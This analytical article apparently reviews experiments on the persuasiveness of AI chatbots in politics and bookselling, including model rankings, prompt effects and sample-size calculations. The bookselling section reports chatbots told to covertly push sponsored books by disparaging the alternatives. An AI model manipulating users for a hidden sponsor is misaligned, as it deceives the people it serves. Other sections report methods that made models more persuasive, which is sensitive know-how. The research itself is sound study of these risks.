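| Against a $15 minimum wage | 16.2 (1.5) | 14.0 (1.5) | 13.4 (1.5) | 10.2 (1.6) |
| Pooled | 18.7 (5.1) | 15.6 (2.9) | 14.7 (4.2) | 11.8 (3.0) |

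The pooled row averages the four combinations using a random-effects model. Chen and colleagues had preregistered a simpler average and report that the results hold with either method. The pooled standard errors are large mainly because every model's effect varied so much across combinations, from 7 to 31 points for Claude. These errors make the comparison between models look less precise than it is, because combinations that were hard for one model tended to be hard for all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat Grok 4 in all four, by 2.2 to 12.3 points.

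Claude's lead over GPT-5 is less secure. GPT-5 was ahead in one of the four combinations on the yes-or-no outcome and in two on the five-point scale. When the chatbots argued for the minimum wage increase, Claude ranked first on the yes-or-no outcome but third on the five-point scale, behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3. These estimates are also the least precise in the experiment, because few persuadees opposed the increase to begin with.

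Grok 4 was in both experiments, which allows a rough comparison between them. When it argued for in-state tuition, its effect was nearly the same in both (18.8 points, then 19.1), while Claude's rose from 22.4 with Sonnet 4 to 31.4 with Sonnet 4.5. The newer Claude model may be more persuasive. But the second experiment included only people who disagreed with the chatbot, so the rise may instead reflect Claude being better than Grok at persuading opponents. Claude's effect on the minimum wage hardly changed between the experiments.

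Refusals don't explain any of these differences. In the first experiment every chatbot argued the side it was given, and in the second, Claude once discussed both sides instead.

### Is a short video a fair baseline?

The human advertisement on immigration lasted 43 seconds, enough time to speak roughly 110 words, while conversations with the chatbot could last up to 500 seconds. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant typed 68. Participants could leave any page after 30 seconds, so some may have missed the end of the advertisement. All four models beat the advertisement, by margins of 5.3 points (Grok 4) to 8.9 points (Claude Sonnet 4).

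Length and interaction could account for the chatbots' whole lead over the human advertisement, since models have about the same lead over their own short messages. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots' average effect on immigration was 50% larger than the advertisement's on the yes-or-no outcome and 37% larger on the five-point scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a short written message by the same model for GPT-4o, and 52% more for OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5. However, the two studies differ in issues and country, and the advertisement was a video rather than a written message.

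The video is a fairer baseline for testing whether chatbots persuade better than campaign advertising, but the experiment measures only how persuasive each is once someone is paying attention. Voters often see advertisements without choosing to, but they would have to agree to a conversation with a chatbot and stay in it without being paid.

The second experiment had no human group because the older models had already beaten the advertisement. The evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 outperform advertising is therefore indirect. This doesn't affect the ranking of the models, because the researchers compared every model in an experiment with the same control group.

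### How the order depends on the prompt

The overall scores average two prompts, and the ranking changes a lot when each prompt is scored separately. Standard errors for the yes-or-no results below are 1.1 to 1.2 points in the August experiment and 2.3 to 5.4 points in the November experiment. The November errors again include variation between issues and sides.

| Model | Plain, yes or no | Information, yes or no | Plain, five-point | Information, five-point |
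|---|---|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| *November 2025* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

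GPT-4.1 ranked second of four under the plain prompt and last under the information prompt. On the five-point scale it went from first to last, though it finished only slightly behind Grok 4. GPT-5 went from first to last on both outcomes. The largest drop was in GPT-5's effect when arguing for the minimum wage, which fell from 28.4 points with the plain prompt to 6.4 with the information prompt.

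A simple way to describe this is to split each score into parts:

effect of model m with prompt p = overall average + model m + prompt p + interaction of m and p

If the interaction between model and prompt were zero, changing the prompt would shift every model's effect by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. In the November experiment, the information prompt raised Claude's effect by 2.9 points and lowered GPT-5's by 9.4, changing the gap between them by 12.3 points. Claude's overall lead over GPT-5 was only 3.1 points. That lead depends on the researchers' choice to weight the two prompts equally, which may not match how people use the models.

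If each model instead gets the prompt that works better for it, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are level on the yes-or-no outcome (20.4 versus 20.3), and GPT-5 is slightly ahead on the five-point scale. This comparison is more relevant to a deliberate influence campaign, whose organisers would try several prompts and keep the best. But they could try many more than these two, and another wording might help Gemini or Grok more. The plain prompt, with which GPT-5 came first, is more relevant to what a model does with little guidance. Claude was ahead of Grok with both prompts, in both experiments and on both outcomes.

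Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first in the 2026 policy experiments with human experts, where Hackenburg and colleagues gave all six models an information prompt. This fits the 2025 results, in which Claude did best with the same kind of prompt. But the ranking used only that prompt, so it can't show whether GPT-5.4, also among the six models, would have done better with a plain one.

### What changed in the conversations

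Chen and colleagues searched their transcripts for reasons the prompt had such different effects. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini sets of ten conversations from two conditions and asked it to suggest why one condition was more persuasive. They compiled ten strategies from its suggestions, and GPT-5.2 then rated 4,790 conversations from the November experiment for each strategy, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). Because they had told GPT-5 mini how persuasive each condition was, it could easily produce explanations that fitted the result. The ratings are somewhat more trustworthy, since a research assistant checked 100 conversations and agreed with the ratings to a significant degree on every strategy.

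The information prompt made the models cite more evidence. GPT-5's average rating for named sources and numbers rose from 1.8 to 4.8, and Claude's from 2.3 to 4.6. GPT-5 also asked persuadees fewer questions about their own situation (4.0 to 2.8) and hedged more (3.1 to 3.6). Claude asked only slightly fewer questions (3.8 to 3.5) and became less combative. These differences might explain why one model became less persuasive and the other more persuasive when both cited more evidence, but the researchers didn't vary them separately.

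Across conversations, the strategy most strongly associated with attitude change was a call to action, such as urging the persuadee to phone a state representative. Each extra point on the call-to-action rating went with an extra 0.38 steps of attitude change on the five-point scale. GPT-5 scored 0.6 points higher on this rating with the plain prompt, which corresponds to an advantage of about 0.23 steps, almost exactly the difference observed. But by the same calculation, Claude should also have done better with the plain prompt, and it did worse. The direction of cause is also doubtful, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a representative once the persuadee agrees, and more likely to rebut someone who keeps objecting. Chen and colleagues therefore treat these figures as associations.

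The rating for sources and numbers had almost no association with attitude change. This conflicts with the explanation in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that prompts that led to more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The American experiments used a cruder measure, a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a count of claims, and covered only two issues, compared with several hundred in the British study. But they also assigned prompts at random, which makes their evidence on prompts hard to dismiss. Changing the prompt made GPT-5 cite far more evidence and reduced its effect by almost half, so citing more facts isn't enough to make a model more persuasive.

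The developer does not explain the difference either. In the British study, the information prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more than it helped an older version of GPT-4o. A few months later, the same wording made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive, at least on the two American issues.

### Scale, post-training and prompting

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* describes the broadest comparison of models from that period. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 British participants discussed 707 issues in total with 19 models, from one small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. To learn what makes a model persuasive, they varied its size, training and instructions.

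Scale here means the amount of computation used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers fitted a straight line to the models' effects:

persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

The coefficient b is the gain from ten times as much computation. Across all models it was 1.6 points (interval 1.1 to 2.1), so a hundredfold increase would add 3.2. After pre-training a model, developers post-train it on examples and feedback so that it holds a conversation and follows instructions, but their methods differ and are mostly undisclosed. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave open models from Meta and Alibaba the same post-training to isolate the effect of scale. Among these models, b was 1.8 (1.4 to 2.3).

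For the models that developers had post-trained themselves, b was 0.3, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. Based on outside estimates of compute, the line for all models would have put GPT-4.5 about 1.2 points above GPT-4o and Grok-3 about 1.7 points above GPT-4o. Scale was clearly a poor guide to how these commercial models ranked, but with so few of them and such rough estimates of their size, the lack of a clear slope doesn't prove that scale stops mattering.

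The most informative comparison was between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues treat as equal in scale and different only in post-training. In a head-to-head test, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. Its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

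The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. In one method, fine-tuning, they trained a model further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations so that it would imitate them. The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. This was a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a persuadee's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

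| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, same post-training | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Information prompt instead of a basic one | 2.3 |
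| Tailoring arguments to the persuadee's details | 0.4 |

Using a reward model to choose among candidate replies raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the older GPT-4o achieved. Commercial models may have gained less because their candidate replies were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from. Of the eight prompts tested, the information prompt worked best. Two techniques from research on human persuasion did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

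The effect was 15.9 points in the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training and prompt the researchers expected to be most persuasive, compared with 9.4 points in the average condition. A user can change several of these settings without changing the model itself. For example, adding a reward model that chooses among replies raises an open model's score by 2.3 points without altering its parameters. A persuasion score therefore describes the combination of a dated model version, its post-training, its instructions and the software around it. Two scores for "GPT-4o" could differ by several points and both be correct, so a score published without those details can't be compared with another.

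### Five models selling books

A finding of no difference between models can be just as hard to interpret. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others asked a chatbot that ran on one of five models, three of them American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The study measured whether participants picked a sponsored book, which would happen about 20% of the time by chance.

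| Condition | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

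The instruction to persuade added 34.4 percentage points compared with the neutral chatbot. The warning and labels together lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues also offered participants a dollar instead of the book, to see whether they valued what they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in every condition, with no significant differences, so there was no sign that persuaded participants liked their choices less. Choosing among books that all cost less than $10 is a fairly easy decision to influence, and the sponsored books were as good on average as the rest.

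Much of the persuasion consisted of making other books less appealing. The chatbots told to persuade wrote 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the alternatives, and they often attached caveats to the alternatives. When they had to hide their intent, the difference fell to 29 words and they used the other techniques less. Salvi and colleagues estimate that such changes account for 57% of the 20.5-point drop between open and hidden persuasion. This too is an association, because the models chose their own techniques in response to each customer.

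Within each condition, no two models differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers conclude that current models as a class have the capacity for commercial persuasion. Their data support this for the average of five models from five developers, but are much weaker evidence that the five are equally persuasive. The researchers chose about 400 participants per condition to detect a 10-point difference between conditions, which leaves only about 80 per model. With hidden persuasion, the standard error of one model's rate is therefore about 5.5 points, and two models would have to differ by about 15 points for the difference to be significant even before correction. Five models with identical true rates would typically show a gap of about 13 points between the highest and the lowest by chance. The experiment could therefore have missed differences as large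 as any between the models in the political studies.

Pooling the three persuasion conditions would give each model about 240 participants and lower the smallest detectable difference to roughly 9 points. But it would also average over three different instructions, and the political experiments give good reason to doubt that the models would rank the same under each.

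## Differences between issues and between people with weak and strong prior attitudes

In the American experiment of November 2025, four chatbots moved opponents of in-state tuition by 19 to 31 percentage points, but supporters by 5 to 9. For each chatbot, arguing the other side of this issue changed the score more than replacing it with any of the other three would have. A persuasion score therefore depends heavily on which position the model argues and whom it is trying to persuade.

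Several things could make people harder to persuade. A persuadee who already agrees can't move much further up the attitude scale. One who disagrees may hold the attitude firmly because they are certain of it, care about it or have defended it before. People who know a subject well have heard many of the arguments and can answer them. Changing one's mind about a party's candidate can mean disagreeing with friends and with how one voted in the past. A model that persuades with facts needs facts the persuadee hasn't heard, which are presumably easier to find about psychedelic drugs than about Donald Trump.

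These causes tend to occur together, so a gap in persuasion between two issues usually has more than one plausible explanation. People who follow politics closely, for example, often know more, hold firmer views and support a party.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) studied elections in three countries. Participants rated their preference between two leading candidates from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that argued for one of them. Another experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelics.

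| Contest | Participants | Comparison | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Harris or Trump | 2,306 | Two opposed models | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Canada, Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | Two opposed models | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) |
| Poland, Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | Two opposed models | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Ballot measure, strong opponents | 99 | "Yes" model and control | 14.8 (6.0 to 23.7) |
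| Ballot measure, people in between | 193 | "Yes" model and "no" model | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Ballot measure, strong supporters | 209 | "No" model and control | −5.6 (−8.9 to −2.3) |

The Canadian and Polish effects are for the standard instructions, which only some of the participants counted in the table received.

The candidate results compare people whom two models tried to persuade in opposite directions, rather than comparing either group with a control group. If both models were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the difference, which is 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in Canada and Poland. Models arguing about British policy moved people by 13.9 points. Attitudes to candidates seem harder to change than attitudes to policies, although the models and instructions also differed.

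American preferences were also steadier for reasons unrelated to the persuader. After accounting for the first rating and the side the model took, second ratings varied with a standard deviation of about 17 points in Canada and Poland but about 11 in the United States (calculated from the published regressions). Americans may have held their preferences more firmly, as one would expect if they had strong party ties. More of them may also have started at 0 or 100, where a rating can change in only one direction. The conversations also differed, since some of the American ones were about the candidates' personalities instead of their policies.

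There is better evidence that facts matter. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some models to avoid facts and evidence. The difference between models arguing for opposing sides fell by 5.9 points in Canada (interval 2.5 to 9.3), leaving about 4.2, and by 7.7 points in Poland (3.7 to 11.8), leaving about 2.2. The software assigned the instructions at random, so much of the persuasion probably depended on facts. American voters may have moved less because they had already heard most of what a model could tell them about Trump and Harris. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants which facts they already knew.

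Lin and colleagues also used a causal forest, a method for identifying the kinds of people on whom a treatment works best. In Canada the most important characteristic was trust in AI, and people who trusted AI more were persuaded more. In Poland it was age, and older people were persuaded less. These analyses were exploratory, and the difference between the countries is a reason not to assume that the same kind of person is easy to persuade everywhere.

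According to Nature Asia (2025), a news site of the journal's publisher, participants knew the model would try to persuade them. It is therefore unclear how far these effects would carry over to a real campaign.

### Position, extremity and strength

From a first rating of 10, researchers can see that a person disagrees with a statement (the attitude's position) and that the answer is 40 points from the middle (its extremity), but not how firmly the person holds the view (its strength). Someone who has never thought about voting rules may answer 10 on a first impression and abandon that view after one good argument, while a person who has studied the subject for years may answer 50 because the considerations balance, and then stay there. To measure strength, researchers need to ask further questions, for example about certainty and importance, or repeat the measurement to see whether the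 answer is stable.

Studies often treat an answer near the end of the scale as a sign of a strong attitude. Lin and colleagues did this when they divided voters on the ballot measure into "strong opponents", "strong supporters" and "non-extreme" participants. If that were right, both groups at the ends should have been harder to move than the people in between, who moved about 11.4 points in each direction. The strong supporters were harder to move, at 5.6 points, but the strong opponents moved 14.8 points. This comparison assumes that the two models were equally effective.

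Each model pushed people away from their starting end of the scale, so the gap between opponents and supporters can't be explained by one group having less room to move. Perhaps supporters of legalising psychedelics knew more about the drugs, or the case for legalising contained more unfamiliar facts than the case against. With only 99 strong opponents, the 9.3-point gap has a standard error of 4.7, so the gap is near the limit of what chance could plausibly explain. The tuition results show a similar asymmetry in a larger sample.

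Hackenburg and colleagues chose the first ten issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* for their moderate average support, but a moderate average doesn't show that individual people hold moderate views or are easy to persuade. An average of 50 can mean that everyone answers 50, or that half the public answers 10 and the other half 90.

To separate position from strength, researchers can measure both before the conversation and let the persuasive effect vary with each:

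second rating = a + b × first rating + c × strength + treated × (d + e × first rating + f × strength) + error

Here e is the change in the persuasive effect for each extra point of initial agreement, and f is the change for each extra point of attitude strength among people with the same initial rating. If firm attitudes resist persuasion, f should be negative. A study that leaves out strength can wrongly attribute some of the effect of strength to initial agreement. To test extremity as well, researchers can add the initial rating's distance from 50 in the same way.

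Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* how confident they were in their attitudes and how important the issue was to them. They gave these answers to some of the models so that the models could tailor their arguments. The main results divide people only by whether they initially disagreed, so they are evidence about position rather than attitude strength. The questions about confidence and importance could be used to estimate f.

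### The models' lead by issue and by persuadee

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on ten policies in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, the June version of their paper on debaters and canvassers. In their first two experiments combined, the models' lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points and was statistically significant on every policy.

Some of this range is due to chance. The two experiments had about 6,500 conversations with unconstrained models and 4,200 with humans, or roughly 650 and 420 per policy. The published intervals imply that second ratings vary by about 20 points around their predicted values. Each policy's lead would then have a standard error of about 1.25 points, and ten policies with identical true leads would typically span almost 4 points. The observed span is 6.6 points, so the lead probably differs between policies, but the true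 leads may range from only about 4 to 8.5 points.

Models can have a larger lead over humans on one policy because people's views on it are easier to change, rather than because models are better suited to it. Suppose that models move people 8 points on one policy and 16 on another, while humans move them 4 and 8. The models' lead doubles from 4 points to 8, but they are twice as persuasive as the humans on both policies. To tell which explanation is right, we need to know the models' and humans' separate effects on each policy.

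The researchers also divided persuadees in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, which produced 49 groups. The models' lead over humans ranged from 3.3 to 10.0 points across these groups and was significant in 46 of them. A real difference can fail to reach significance in a small group, so the other three results are not evidence that humans matched the models.

Only two of the 14 characteristics reliably changed the lead after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives across many tests. The lead fell from 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of first rating to 3.7 points for those at the 75th. It also fell from 7.0 to 5.4 points between the same percentiles of knowledge of the issue before the conversation.

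The knowledge result fits the idea that models persuade better by supplying facts, because well-informed people have less to learn. Persuadees also rated their learning about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale when the models had to write at human speed and length, which supports the same idea. But the models' lead was only 23% smaller at the higher level of knowledge, so a lack of knowledge can't be the main reason for it. The lead would also shrink by 23% if well-informed people were that much harder for every persuader to move.

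It is also unclear whether the facts have to be new. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each extra claim may add a little persuasion, or that more claims may raise the chance of including one that suits the person being persuaded. A long list of claims might also make a case look strong regardless of their content, in which case even familiar facts would help.

### How much the room on the scale explains

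People who already agreed with a policy had less room to increase their agreement. This alone could produce the drop from 8.7 points to 3.7, depending on how the scale limits people's answers.

The simplest possibility is a hard limit, where people move as far as they otherwise would unless they reach 100. Suppose that, without a limit, models would move everyone by an average of 17 points and humans by 8.3, a lead of 8.7, and that individual shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. For people who start at 70, the limit would cut the models' average by 3.1 points and the humans' by 1.4, so the lead would shrink by 1.7. For people who start at 85, it would shrink by about 4. The observed drop is 5 points, so a hard limit would explain most of it only if the 75th percentile was well above 70.

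The scale may also restrict people more gradually. If each persuader moves people a fixed share of the distance to 100, both the persuasive effect and the models' lead are proportional to the distance left. The models' lead is 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of prior attitudes and 3.7 at the 75th, a ratio of 2.35. If those percentiles were at 30 and 70 on the scale, people would have 70 and 30 points left to move, a ratio of 2.33, which would account for the entire drop. If they were at 50 and 70, the ratio would be only 1.67 and the predicted lead at the 75th percentile would be 5.2 points, so the rest of the drop would need another explanation.

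A result in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* fits the gradual version. In the average condition, people who initially disagreed moved 1.6 times as far as people overall (15.2 points versus 9.4). In the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, they moved 1.7 times as far (26.5 versus 15.9). If people moved a fixed share of the remaining distance, the ratio would be constant like this. But the second ratio comes from only 500 conversations, and people who disagree might be proportionally easier to persuade for other reasons.

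Less room could account for all of the drop, but we can't tell from the percentiles alone whether it does. The researchers have released the data, so one could check this by plotting the models' and humans' effects separately at each first rating. If room were the only cause, the effects should fall steadily towards zero as first ratings approach 100, and they should not differ further between people who hold the same position firmly and those who hold it weakly.

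Lin and colleagues' data on voting show a stronger ceiling effect. The median American participant already put their likelihood of voting at 100%. Among Harris supporters below 100%, those who talked with the pro-Harris model rated their likelihood of voting 5.2 points higher afterward than those who talked with the pro-Trump model. Among those already at 100%, the difference was 0.5 points. For Trump supporters, the corresponding differences in favor of the pro-Trump model were 4.0 and 0.8 points.

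Comparisons by starting point also need a comparison group at each starting point. In Canada, Carney supporters who initially put their likelihood of voting below 100% became 5.4 points more likely to vote after talking with the pro-Carney model, and those who started at 100% became 1.2 points less likely. Regression to the mean could produce this pattern even without persuasion, because people who give an unusually low first answer tend to give a higher one the second time, and people at 100% can only stay there or fall. Compared with Carney supporters who had talked with the opposing model, the average gain was 0.5 points (−1.7 to 2.7). The drop from 8.7 points to 3.7 doesn't have this problem, because it compares people with similar first ratings who talked with models or humans.

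### How the choice of issues changes a score

A researcher could get a high persuasion score by choosing policies that few people have thought about and measuring only people who oppose them, or a low score by asking about presidential candidates. Researchers who aren't seeking a particular score still have to choose issues, and their reasons for choosing can affect the result.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* shows that researchers make many choices in assembling even a very broad set of issues. Hackenburg and colleagues started with ten issues, then collected 611 topics from the website of the polling company YouGov. They used GPT-4o to remove topics that were irrelevant to British politics, too specific to Britain or about individual people, leaving 384. They then chose 15 policy areas, and GPT-4o divided each into six subtopics and wrote two liberal and two conservative positions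 for each subtopic, adding 360 positions. The researchers checked all 744 by hand and kept 697, for a total of 707 with the original ten.

The resulting set of topics is broad and politically balanced, but it isn't a random sample of everything people disagree about. The researchers removed topics about individual people, which excluded attitudes to politicians, where Lin and colleagues found their smallest effect. The average of 9.4 points therefore applies to policy positions like those the researchers collected and generated.

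The headline results average over these issues, and differences in effect between them would be hard to estimate. The second and third experiments had 47,417 participants for 697 positions, or about 68 per position. If one in ten of those were in the control group, the estimated effect for a single position would have a standard error of about 6 points, even if individual ratings varied by only 15 points around their predicted values. A list of the most and least persuadable issues would then mostly reflect chance.

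In the experiments with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters choose the policies to give the humans a better chance. This may have reduced the models' lead, but positions that are easy for debaters to argue may also be easy for models, which would raise both effects. Models with the information prompt averaged 10.6 points on the broad British set and 13.9 on the debaters' ten policies. The difference could reflect newer models, easier policies or both.

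Even on a single issue, the score depends on which question the researchers ask. After a conversation in favour of the psychedelics measure, strong opponents' support for the measure rose by 14.8 points and their support for legalising psychedelics in general by 17.2. Their support for legalising drugs overall rose by only 7.6 points, and their views on cannabis hardly changed (−1.3 points, interval −7.1 to 4.5). A benchmark based only on the question about drugs overall would have recorded about half the effect.

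### Differences that change a ranking

The earlier equation for models and prompts has the same form for issues:

effect of model m on issue i = overall average + model m + issue i + interaction of m and i

If every model argues the same issues, an issue's overall difficulty lowers all their scores equally, and their ranking changes between issues only if some models do relatively better on particular issues. If researchers test one model on easy issues and another on hard ones, the first may rank higher only because its issues were easier.

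Results in the November experiment varied both between issues and between people with weak and strong prior attitudes. The table below is calculated from its yes-or-no results, which treat each side of an issue separately.

| Chatbot's position | Average of four models, in points | Grok 4's effect ÷ Claude Sonnet 4.5's | Claude's lead over GPT-5, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| For in-state tuition | 24.6 | 0.61 | 8.9 |
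| Against in-state tuition | 6.6 | 0.69 | −2.0 |
| For a $15 minimum wage | 16.5 | 0.66 | 2.6 |
| Against a $15 minimum wage | 13.5 | 0.63 | 2.2 |

The average effect varied almost fourfold across issues, but Grok's effect was always 61% to 69% of Claude's. Grok trailed Claude by 2.2 to 12.3 points, and this variation counts as an interaction in the equation above. An interaction of this kind changes the size of a lead but not the order of the models, and it makes easy issues contribute most to the gap between two models' average scores.

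Claude led GPT-5 by 8.9 points when arguing for in-state tuition but trailed it by 2.0 points when arguing against. In a test consisting only of these arguments, Claude would rank above GPT-5 as long as more than about 18% of the conversations argued in favour. The evidence for this reversal is moderate, since the change in Claude's lead is roughly two and a half standard errors and is the largest of several changes one could pick out.

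Testing every model on the same issues removes differences in difficulty between their tests. Reusing the set takes little work and makes scores from different years easier to compare. But opinions change and facts become familiar, so the same issue can become harder or easier over time. Developers could also train their models on a public set. And if the set favors one model, recruiting more participants will only make that model's advantage look more certain.

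Drawing issues at random from a long list lets researchers generalise to the whole list and prevents them from choosing convenient issues. Someone still has to write the list, and the result applies only to the issues on it. Each issue also gets fewer participants, and deciding how to divide them between issues requires a separate calculation. All the models should argue the same random sample of issues, because otherwise differences in difficulty between the samples would affect the ranking.

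Adjusting for prior attitudes makes different groups of participants more comparable. Suppose a model moves opponents by 15 points and supporters by 5. The average shift will be 12 points in a sample with 70% opponents and 8 in one with 30%, but weighting each sample so that opponents count for half gives 10 in both. The adjustment needs enough people at each starting point. It also corrects only for what the researchers measured, so adjusting for initial attitude ratings alone won't account for differences in attitude strength, knowledge or party ties.

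Publishing the effects by issue lets readers weight the issues themselves and see where the ranking of two models reverses. But it also produces many imprecise estimates, and it is easy to pick out the most striking ones. Even with about 1,000 conversations per policy, the models' lead over humans had a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points on each policy. Pulling each estimate towards the overall average, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for individual human persuaders, reduces the number of estimates that are extreme only by chance, but it can hide a real exception when an issue has few participants.

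## How many participants and issues a ranking needs

Two equally persuasive models will almost never get identical scores, because each talks to different people. A study therefore needs enough statistical power to distinguish a real difference from chance. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They call a difference significant at the 5% level if equally persuasive models would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time.

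### Comparing two models

Suppose n people talk to each model, and their second ratings vary around the predicted values with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two models' averages then has a standard error of √(2σ²/n).

A difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the truth as above it. To reach significance 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting it equal to 2.80 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives

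participants per model = 15.7 × σ² / difference²

For attitudes to British policy, σ is about 20 points. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 1,396 conversations with constrained models and 1,081 with coached debaters, and the width of their interval implies a σ of 20.8. In the American election experiment, σ was about 11. Chen and colleagues recorded support for in-state tuition as yes or no, and their standard errors suggest a σ of about 35 percentage points.

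| Difference to detect, in points | σ = 11 | σ = 20 | σ = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 per model | 250 | 770 |
| 2 | 480 | 1,570 | 4,810 |
| 1 | 1,900 | 6,280 | 19,200 |

Elections aren't an easy test, despite the low numbers for σ = 11. Persuasive effects on American voters were also much smaller, so the differences between models are probably smaller too.

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many participants, and leading models can be close in persuasiveness. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 1.25 points more persuasive than GPT-4.5. They could detect this difference (p = .004) because the experiment had nearly 20,000 participants and only four models.

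The σ of 20 is the standard deviation after adjusting for the first rating. This adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and second ratings. If r is 0.8, the unadjusted standard deviation would be about 33 points, and detecting a 2-point difference would take 4,360 people per model instead of 1,570. Asking for a rating before the conversation is far cheaper than recruiting more people. Subtracting the first rating from the second works almost as well when r is 0.8, but it does not reduce the required sample when r is 0.5, and it makes the estimate less precise when r is lower.

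### Testing a published ranking

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for in-state tuition by 22.4 points and Grok 4 by 18.8, with standard errors of 1.4 and 1.3. If these estimates were independent, the standard error of their 3.6-point difference would be √(1.4² + 1.3²), or 1.9. The difference would then be about 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of statistical significance.

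But the estimates share a control group, which the researchers call the placebo group. As in the donation experiment, chance variation in that group shifts both effects together, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The correct calculation removes this shared error:

variance of the difference = V_Claude + V_Grok − 2 × V_placebo

V_Claude and V_Grok are the squared standard errors of the two effects, and V_placebo is the squared standard error of the placebo group's average. About 1,000 people discussed immigration with each model, and about 2,000 were in the placebo group. If answers varied equally in every group, the placebo group accounts for a third of each effect's variance. The standard error of the difference then falls to about 1.6, and Claude's lead is 2.3 standard errors from zero (p = .02). Answers in the placebo group probably varied less, since nobody had tried to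 persuade its members, so Claude's lead is likely between 1.9 and 2.3 standard errors from zero.

A control group shows how persuasive each model is, but it adds almost nothing to a comparison between models. Researchers who only want a ranking could divide the 2,000 control participants among the models instead.

Claude and Grok are also only one of the six pairs among four models. If all four were equally persuasive, there would still be about a 20% chance that at least one pair differed significantly. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so the difference between any two models must be significant at the 0.8% level, which requires at least 2.64 standard errors. Claude's lead over Grok on immigration is smaller than that. With the correction, the 15.7 in the formula becomes 24.2, so detecting a 2-point difference would take 2,420 people per model. The correction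 gets stricter as models are added, because seven models form 21 pairs and 19 form 171.

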